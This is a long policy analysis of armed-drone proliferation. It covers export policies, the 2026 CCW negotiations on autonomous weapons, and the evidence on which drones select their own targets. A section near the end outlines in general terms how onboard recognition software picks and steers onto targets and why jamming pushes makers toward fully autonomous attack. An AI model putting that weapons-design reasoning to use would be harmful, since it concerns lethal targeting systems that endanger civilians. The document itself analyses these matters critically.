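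They also give an example of the influence a sale can bring. France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers, and the United States can cut off parts and ammunition to a customer that breaks the rules. CNAS (2017) proposed using this kind of influence by selling to close partners and allies that accepted principles for proper use. The expected result is at least as many drones in the world, but with more of them owned by states that the seller can hold to conditions.

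US governments have since moved a long way towards this position, though their stated reasons have changed. The State Department loosened its policy again in September 2025, stressing American competitiveness and new markets. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The 2026 rule on commercial drones had a similar rationale. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the administration thought the old controls hurt American companies without doing much for national security. On the same day, the administration imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones. The State Department still describes the MTCR as important, but a policy designed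 to win customers gives officials less reason to insist on conditions that drive them away. The Washington Institute (2025), which supported the 2025 change, noted afterwards that there were still no clear principles on which drones the United States would sell, and to whom.

Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) names the United Arab Emirates among the likely beneficiaries of the new policy. The country is also the reported supplier of the RSF. American conditions might stop it from passing on American drones, but they would not apply to the Chinese ones it already has.

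Critics also worry that looser rules help spread weapons suited to targeted killing or domestic repression. Horowitz (2017) called this a substantive criticism and replied that drone exports were growing anyway, so the existing limits had not achieved their purpose. In an essay with Schwartz and Fuhrmann, he concedes that drones will probably spread faster once the United States joins in. On this view, gaining a say in how states use drones justifies the faster spread.

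That trade is only worthwhile if American sales replace other sellers' sales, and there is little sign that they do. CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after it relaxed its policy in 2020. *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, by Sanders, Butchart and colleagues, found that American exports had grown but went mainly to trusted allies. The study was funded by General Atomics, which makes the Reaper. A Reaper sold to Italy does not reduce Turkish sales to Mali. To compete for Mali, the United States would have to accept a customer it has been reluctant to arm, or drop the conditions that are supposed to make its sales better.

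Competing for buyers may require even more, because many of them want to make drones as well as own them. Ford's policy continued to rule out transferring the technology to produce the larger types. Turkey reported in May 2026 that it had agreed to build a plant in Kazakhstan to co-produce its Anka drone. An American company could lose to an offer like that even if it had the better aircraft.

Turkey can also make the argument for competing, as its own case for exporting shows. If each seller treats the others' exports as a reason to export, each can believe it is acting responsibly while total exports keep rising.

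### Accept the spread

Many of the parts in a small drone are sold openly. The Houthis smuggle drones from Iran, but the Arab Center reports that they also make some components and adapt parts from civilian drones. Despite sanctions, intermediaries supply the group with gyroscopes, ignition systems and small aircraft engines from commercial markets. Goxho cites a UN report that Islamic State's West African branch imports spare parts and assembles its drones locally.

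Skills spread just as easily. Goxho describes Ukrainian specialists training rebels in northern Mali to use drones steered through an optical fibre, which makes them very hard to jam. The number of non-state groups carrying out drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. The number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 over the same period. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) conclude that the spread of drone "ecosystems" is a bigger security problem for NATO countries than the spread of the weapon itself, and they urge Europe to build its own ecosystem. Export licences are poorly suited to stopping an ecosystem from spreading, because there may be no single shipment to refuse.

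People who accept the spread want governments to focus on defences and on rules for how armies use drones. CNAS made a similar proposal in 2022, urging the United States to help allies build drones and to develop ways to counter rivals' drones. If this approach succeeds, drones will still be widespread, but fewer will reach their targets, and armies will have clearer limits on whom they may attack.

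Cost is the obvious difficulty. Goxho puts a Shahed at about $50,000 and the Patriot missile that shoots it down at about $4 million, 80 times as much. Across the interceptors used in the Gulf in 2026, she estimates that defenders spent $20 to $600 for each dollar Iran spent, which no country can keep up for long against an enemy that can keep producing weapons.

Ukraine has found a partial answer in small interceptor drones, which the Arab Center prices at $1,000 to $2,000 each, compared with about $7,000 for the lowest estimate of a Shahed's price. The comparison leaves out radars, crews and interceptors that miss, but it suggests that defence need not be expensive. Poorer countries are further from an effective defence. The Arab Center says the Sudanese army intercepted about 13 per cent of drones and the RSF 2.3 per cent. Advice to invest in defences offers little in the near future to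 most of the people now living under drone attack.

The claim that parts and knowledge cannot be controlled is also much more plausible for some weapons than for others. CNAS's (2024) study of the war in Ukraine found that Ukrainian forces could not fully match Russia's military drones because those drones relied on specifically military technology. Sudan's army could not build a TB2 from parts bought online. It seems consistent to accept that small drones will spread and still try to restrict larger ones.

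### Will the spread limit itself?

A more optimistic reason for leaving supply alone is that few buyers will be able to use what they get. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli made this case in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. They argued that making advanced weapons requires laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country cannot simply borrow from other industries. Using them well also requires trained organisations and supporting infrastructure, such as communications networks.

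Gilli and Gilli tested the argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and advanced combat drones. They judged fears about the spread to be greatly exaggerated because even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such weapons. A shorter version, The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), adds that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat many of the drones of the time. Gilli and Gilli concluded in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power between states.

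Their second obstacle resembles adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich states, while deep reorganisation favours young or flexible forces because established ones have more habits and interests to overcome. Under this theory, a poor or small armed group may therefore adopt a cheap innovation sooner than a large army if using it requires new ways of working.

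Several buyers of Chinese armed drones have had the kind of trouble Gilli and Gilli would expect. Drone Wars UK records that in 2019 only one of Iraq's CH-4 drones was reportedly working, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Jordan was dissatisfied with its six and put them up for sale. Algeria lost several in apparent tests or training.

But an exporter can sell the skills a buyer lacks along with the aircraft. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in Nagorno-Karabakh that autumn, so soon that Drone Wars UK thinks Turkish contractors may have flown them. Contractors probably also fly the drones in eastern Libya. The seller then has some control, since it could withdraw the crews, but the buyer's lack of skills no longer protects the people on the ground.

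Cheap drones are a stronger objection to the argument about production. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) reports that by 2025 Ukraine had the capacity to make 10 million, and that drones engaged 80 to 85 per cent of targets at the front. Much of this growth came from outside the traditional arms industry. *Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies* argues that the role of civilian technology and volunteers challenges older theories in which generals and national strategy drive innovation. Ukraine has shown that an army can do a great deal with simple drones, even though Gilli and Gilli had good evidence that advanced ones were hard to make.

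The argument about organisation has held up much better. Ukraine had to create new kinds of unit before it could use all these drones. Its brigades formed the first drone assault companies at the beginning of 2023, according to OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw. A separate branch of the armed forces followed in June 2024, and in February 2025 five of the best units began developing a new way to hold the front, with a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep. The consultancy RANE, in *Drones Are Redefining Asymmetric Warfare* (2025), thinks Ukraine's drones succeeded only because the country also had money, industry, political will, suitable terrain and an army willing to speed up its procurement. Few buyers of Turkish or Iranian drones have all of these.

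Horowitz now gives cheap drones more weight. CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) summarizes an essay from the same year in which he, Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz wrote that recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations marked a turning point. This is compatible with his theory, since low cost removes the financial barrier and Ukraine's army was flexible enough to overcome the organizational one.

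But an armed group needs far less skill to terrorise a town than to win a battle. It can send a one-way attack drone to the coordinates of a market or a refinery without a drone corps or a doctrine. Gilli and Gilli were writing about war and the balance of power between states, and their article may be right about that but still be a poor guide to Sudan.

### The facts in dispute

Each policy depends on answers to factual questions, and the same answer can help one and hurt another.

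- **Can a refused buyer get a comparable weapon elsewhere, and how soon?** Supporters of restriction need the substitute to be late, worse or more expensive. Supporters of competition need it to be readily available, because otherwise their own refusals would do more good than their sales.
- **How much control does a seller have after delivery?** Restriction and competition both rely on spare parts, ammunition and contract terms to influence the buyer. If customers ignore the terms and find other suppliers, the case for accepting the spread becomes much stronger.
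- **Can anyone put pressure on the sellers?** Western governments could restrict Turkish exports without Turkey's agreement if its drones need engines or sensors that only Western companies make. They could not do so for long if each refusal leads Turkey to develop a replacement.
- **Do embargoes and export regimes change what arrives?** A ban that smugglers evade may still reduce quantities or raise prices. If it does neither, money spent on enforcing it might do more good in air defence.
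- **How much skill will the next weapons require?** Software that steers a drone and recognises its target can replace some of an operator's training. The more of this work it does reliably, the less the shortage of trained crews will limit the spread.

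## The case for binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the case against

Supply policies try to influence who gets drones and from whom, while supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to regulate the weapons themselves. They reason that if every maker had to ensure that people keep control over what a weapon attacks, it would matter less whether the seller was American, Turkish or Iranian.

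### The case for a treaty

Most supporters of binding rules want states to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot properly control, and to limit how armies use the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the use of all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes much the same position. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president first called jointly for new law in October 2023, and Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning of crossing a "moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

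International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already forbids attacks on civilians. Supporters of binding rules object that it doesn't specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that finds its own targets. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states need to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. One army could then approve every strike while another approved only a search area, and both could claim to be in control.

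A treaty could also cover exports directly. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which bans members from using such weapons or transferring them to anyone. It is often cited as a ban that came before the weapon was used, and 111 states had joined by May 2026, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A similar ban on transferring autonomous weapons would weaken the exporters' argument that a competitor will make any sale they refuse, if the competitor joined too.

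### The case against

Russia and the United States lead the opposition to binding rules. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason to add restrictions in advance. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. It proposed a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed.

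The point about civilians has some merit, since a munition that recognises a tank may be less likely to hit a nearby bus than one guided by coordinates alone. But the ICRC's proposal would probably allow such a weapon, under restrictions, if its behaviour were predictable. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons but may not be sufficient. Humanitarian law already applied to blinding lasers before 1995, and states still thought a specific ban was worth having.

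For years opponents could also point out that states had not agreed what an autonomous weapon was. This objection became much weaker on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a working definition by consensus. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

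The group's chair explained the difference shortly before the adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific target, but the definition applies if they name only a class of objects and the weapon decides which ones to attack. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

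The United States welcomed this definition as flexible and clear, but said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. India pointed to the speed of technical change and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Opponents can still argue that detailed rules are premature, but the definition makes it much harder to argue that states don't know what they would be regulating.

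Singapore worried instead that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out, though it described binding law as what many would consider the "gold standard". 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against negotiations in October 2026 and China abstained, so a protocol might restrain Japan but none of these three neighbours, leaving Japan without the weapons and no safer from them.

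### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. The convention has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can prevent the others from even starting to negotiate a new protocol.

That rule had already weakened the experts' report. Ireland, Brazil and Norway regretted that the final version omitted earlier language on making weapons reliable, predictable and traceable, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), by August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

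The conference considered three main proposals. The talks came to focus on the one from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

| Proposal or decision | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding text | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
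| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | a protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | an instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text then changed. Løvold favours a treaty, and the later talks were held in private.

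1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected it to object to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak.
2. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
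4. During the night the majority gave up one element after another. The "framework protocol" became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
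6. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted a final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, under which the experts are to develop an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. In their report, they must recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the experts' report from September.

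Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought a compromise, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). These accounts are compatible, because Russia seems to have forced the last changes, but the United States had asked for a non-binding text from the start, and the outcome leaves it free to insist on one in 2028.

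*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The mandate is some progress, because it covers the instrument itself and the previous one covered only the instrument's elements. But the experts must also agree on the instrument's legal status by consensus, so any party will be able to block a protocol again in 2028.

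### Where Turkey, Israel and Iran stand

The three exporters do not vote or argue as a bloc. Their votes are easiest to compare in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, where all member states can vote.

| Exporter | First Committee vote, 2023 | First Committee vote, 2026 | Position in the CCW, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | abstained | not among the five opponents | against a binding instrument |
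| Israel | abstained | against | for further discussion in the CCW |
| Iran | abstained | not among the five opponents | reportedly open to a protocol |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports the 2023 votes. In 2026 Israel joined Belarus, North Korea, Russia and the United States in voting against. Turkey and Iran must have voted in favour, abstained or not voted. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General, while the 2026 resolution urged the CCW to begin negotiations. Israel may therefore have held the same view throughout and voted against only when a resolution called for more than study.

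Turkey has explained its position in the most detail. On the last day of the experts' talks, it said their work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument. It accepted the report on several conditions, some of which would protect its drone industry. Turkey said that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that one paragraph allowed autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised. It added that nothing in the report should restrict research and industry or oblige states to share source code or training data. A broad reading of "authorised limits" could allow a weapon to choose its own targets within an approved area.

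Israel was much briefer at the September meeting. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum, stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge the result, and offered to continue the discussion. This statement and its October vote suggest that Israel is content with talks as long as they don't become treaty negotiations.

The evidence on Iran is weaker. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report lists Iran with China among states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. The same summary counts NATO states among the supporters but says Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, so its categories are imprecise. Iran also appears not to have joined the CCW. If so, the conference did not need its consent, and a protocol would not bind Iran unless it joined, so it would risk little by supporting one.

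None of the three has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Turkey pointed this out itself to make clear that the experts' wording on legal reviews gave it no new duty. States that say existing law is enough often rely on these reviews, but the three exporters have no treaty obligation to carry them out.

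### Routes outside the CCW

The General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia and the United States cannot block a vote there. Support for its resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed high while their requests have become more ambitious. The First Committee approved the initial resolution in 2023 with 164 votes in favor. A year later, 161 states supported talks in New York open to every UN member, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. There were 156 votes in favor in 2025 and 163 in 2026.

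The Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, the Assembly adopted the text by vote within days. But the 163 votes in 2026 were for negotiations in the CCW, on an "instrument" that need not be binding. Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks there. South Africa, for example, called for a negotiating mandate in September but also warned against moving the subject to other forums. Løvold thinks states that want rules will now have to work outside the CCW.

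Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. Supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster-munition treaty did this after talks in the CCW had disappointed them. Such a group can write stricter rules because it doesn't need Russian or American consent, but its treaty binds only the states that join.

Other governments have worked on voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Israel attended the first summit but did not endorse its closing statement. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not.

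The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Turkey and Israel but not Iran. They agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, carry out legal reviews of their weapons and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons, set conditions for exports or include any means of enforcement, so Turkey and Israel could endorse it without changing what they sell. It may be most useful as a standard that customers could cite when asking a Turkish or Israeli company how it had tested a weapon's software.

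### What a treaty could do without the main exporters

The landmine treaty influenced even states that never joined it. Turkey joined, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran did not. The open trade in anti-personnel mines still almost disappeared, because most buyers had renounced them. The cluster-munition treaty has a weaker record. Turkey, Israel and Iran do not belong to it, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania has since left that treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. These withdrawals suggest that states are most likely to abandon a ban when they expect to need the weapon.

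A treaty on autonomous weapons would require less than a ban on drones, which is hard to imagine because armies value drones far more than they valued landmines. A company could keep selling the same aircraft as long as a person approved each target, so complying would cost it less than giving up the product. But cheating would be easier than with landmines, which an inspector can identify by sight, because a buyer could switch off a drone's request for approval after delivery.

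If the exporters stayed out, a treaty would have to work mainly by binding their customers, and some of the most important customers seem unlikely to join. Mali and Niger, which have both bought Turkish drones, voted against even the modest resolution of 2023. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The armed groups that Iran supplies cannot join a treaty. African opinion is mixed, however. In September 2026 Algeria called for negotiations on behalf of the CCW's African parties, a group that includes several of Turkey's customers.

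European states would have more influence over Turkey than over Iran, because Baykar has an Italian subsidiary and a joint venture with Leonardo. If Italy joined a treaty that forbade its members to help anyone make banned weapons, as the landmine and cluster-munition treaties do, those companies could not work on such a weapon even if Turkey did not join. Baykar would then have to design any weapon it built with them to require a person's approval to attack, or build the fully autonomous version elsewhere.

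## Do the exported weapons choose their own targets?

Few of the exported weapons have been shown to choose their own targets. The clearest case is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that attacks radars. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more famous because of a UN report on Libya, but nobody has shown that it attacked anyone without an operator's approval. The best evidence of drones picking targets by camera involves drones that Russia developed itself.

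The table places the main weapons on the four-step scale: (1) navigating alone, (2) holding a target that an operator has locked, (3) recognising targets for a person to approve, and (4) attacking without approval.

| Weapon | Developed by | Step | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | 4 | attacks any air-defence radar it detects in its search area |
| Harop | Israel | 2 | an operator picks the target over a video link |
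| Kargu-2 | Turkey | 3, possibly 4 | its maker advertised an autonomous mode but says an operator approves each attack |
| Basic Shahed-136 | Iran | 1 | flies to coordinates set before launch |
| Shahed-136/Geran-2 with Nvidia computer | Russia, on an Iranian airframe | at least 1 | the computer could run recognition software, but the part alone doesn't show that it did |
| K2 | Turkey | 1, with 3 claimed | the evidence comes from its maker |
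| V2U | Russia | probably 4 | late-2025 wrecks had recognition software and no link to an operator |
| Molniya with Nvidia computer | Russia | 4, within a site that a person chose | wrecks had no antennas, and investigators could read the list of target types |

### Israeli and Iranian designs

A crew on the ground fires the Harpy towards an area where they expect air defences. The weapon can circle there for up to nine hours, and it dives on any air-defence radar whose emissions it picks up. The long wait helps because radar crews often switch off their sets to hide. This description comes from an article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Nobody selects the particular radar or approves the attack, so the Harpy is at step 4. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "an autonomous weapon". It also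 seems to fit the definition that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026, since its users choose an area and a kind of object but leave the specific target and the timing to the weapon.

One objection is that the same reasoning would make a landmine autonomous. But a high position on the scale does not by itself make a weapon dangerous to civilians. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on unconventional weapons, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but software that relies on camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people reflects this difference. The Harpy, which targets radars, would probably fall outside the ban and face only limits on where and for how long armies could use it.

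The Harop, a later weapon from the same company, is at step 2 because an operator normally chooses its target over a video link. A radar can be identified by its signal, but it is much harder to tell from a camera image whose truck is in view, so the operator has more to judge.

The basic Shahed-136 does not choose its own targets. The Turkish analyst Hursit Dingil told Soylu that Iran's drone programme "lacks proven capabilities" in using AI for autonomous attacks.

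Russia has changed some of the Shaheds it builds. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence added an entry to War & Sanctions, its database of captured parts. The entry, *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025), lists this small computer among the components of a Shahed-136/Geran-2 labelled MS001. The Jetson can run AI software on board without a data link. It could compare the ground below with stored pictures, hold a target that an operator had locked, or search for targets itself. These uses involve different degrees of autonomy, and the entry identifies only the hardware. The entry also provides little evidence of what Iran sells, since it shows what Russia does with an Iranian airframe.

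### What the UN Panel reported from Libya

In the spring of 2020, Turkish weapons and advisers helped Libya's UN-recognised government drive the forces of Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021, S/2021/229, para. 63) states that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The report adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it calls a "fire, forget and find" capability.

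Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treats this as proof that autonomous weapons were used. The Panel's wording supports a weaker conclusion.

- The Panel named two kinds of weapon joined by "or", and did not attribute any particular strike to the Kargu-2.
- It described how the weapons were programmed. A weapon that doesn't need a link may still have one, and the Panel did not say that any attack took place without it.
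- It did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor noticed. The next paragraph does mention "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean Haftar's troops, but the sentence is about their Pantsir air-defence systems.
- Government forces were also firing howitzers and rockets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that this makes it even harder to attribute casualties to one weapon.

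The physical evidence can show that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but not who or what chose its targets. The Panel lists the weapon among Turkey's transfers to the government side, as identified on 27 May 2020, and refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic about it. Delivery mattered to the Panel because it was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya*, in Uganda's Observer, reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were recovered later. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

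It is also unclear how the Panel learned about the programming. Aviation Week's *UN* says that the claim rests on a single confidential source, but the footnote citing such a source is attached to a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones. Another footnote, covering the whole account of the fighting, lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank studies, social media and the Panel's own analysis. The claim may therefore have had more support than Aviation Week suggests, but readers cannot tell which source it came from. The Panel visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the offensive. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that investigators could hardly have established that the drones flew without an operator unless they had equipment to intercept the radio signals.

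Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone carries it out, according to EurAsian Times. But the company had advertised an autonomous mode as well as a manual one, Gizmodo reports, and claimed that machine learning let the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people.

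Both statements could be true. If the "autonomous mode" finds a target and then waits for the operator's approval, the Kargu-2 is at step 3, and many journalists read too much into the brochure. But STM had a commercial reason to make the drone sound independent, and after the UN report it had good reason to emphasize human control. Güleryüz was also better placed to describe the drone's design than what its users did in Libya.

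Autonomous use in Libya is possible but unproven, and Kallenborn and McDonald disagree about it less than the headlines suggest. Kallenborn thinks the Panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use, and at the time he wrote of a new chapter in which AI-guided weapons kill people. Yet in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) he says, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". McDonald accepts that the Kargu-2 could be used this way.

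A Harpy on the Panel's list is a better candidate than the Kargu-2 for an autonomous weapon in Libya. It was identified on 6 April 2020 on the same side as the Kargu-2, and the list names no supplier. If someone fired that Harpy at one of Haftar's radars, the attack would have been autonomous in the strict sense, regardless of what the Kargu-2 did.

### How jamming pushes makers towards onboard recognition

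An operator needs the video link most in the last seconds of an attack, when it is least reliable. The drone is then close to any jammer protecting the target and often so low that buildings or hills block the signal. Makers have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon through the final part of its flight.

The simple version works at step 2. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes its use on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made largely of foam and plywood. The software follows the locked target only as a moving patch that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. Control through an optical fibre would also defeat jamming, but the cable's weight reduces range and payload.

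This kind of guidance is now common in Russia. CSIS found it on every mass-produced Molniya, a drone that initially cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

More advanced software finds the target itself. Before the flight, developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures of, say, trucks or fuel tanks, and load it onto the drone's computer.

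1. The camera sends each frame to the computer.
2. The network marks any object that resembles one of its stored types, and gives each match a score for how confident it is.
3. The software discards matches below a set score and chooses among the rest, for example by taking the highest score or the most valuable type.
4. It follows the chosen object from frame to frame and steers the drone into it.

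If developers lower the minimum score in the third stage, the drone will miss fewer real targets that are partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle, but it will attack more things that only look like targets.

A designer can put a request for approval between the third and fourth stages, which keeps the weapon at step 3. But the request has to travel over a radio link, which jamming can cut. A maker that wants a drone to find targets under heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to go straight from step 2 to step 4. A drone built that way can operate without a radio, which leaves the enemy no control signal to jam but also means nobody can call off the attack.

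### Russia's self-targeting drones

Russia appears to have followed this path with the V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have contacted them. According to CSIS, those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate with the outside. They navigated without satellite signals, using a laser altimeter and other onboard sensors.

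The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used network for detecting objects in images, on a Jetson Orin computer. The later V2U very probably works at step 4, because it has software that finds targets and no radio for requesting approval. CSIS is slightly more cautious, concluding that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It also describes the V2U as recognising objects by contrast, shape and motion instead of by category. That seems inconsistent with YOLOv5, which is built to sort objects into categories.

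The evidence on how the V2U behaves in groups is weaker. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that they selected targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have redirected these seven. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

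The strongest case so far comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city where a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated the attack. Two Russian outlets summarise its findings in *NYT* (Meduza, 2026) and *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026). The drone was a Molniya, the same cheap type that CSIS had said could only track a target its operator had locked onto. Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking this one worked without an operator.

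- The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and reach Russia despite export restrictions.
- The data on the computer was unencrypted. Investigators found terrain images for navigation, along with code showing which types of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

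Each of the first three points could also be true of a drone that doesn't choose its own targets, since a basic Shahed flies without an operator and a Jetson can be used for navigation alone. The code makes this case much stronger than the Libyan one. The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the Times article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But Times reporters saw two similar unexploded drones and photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product.

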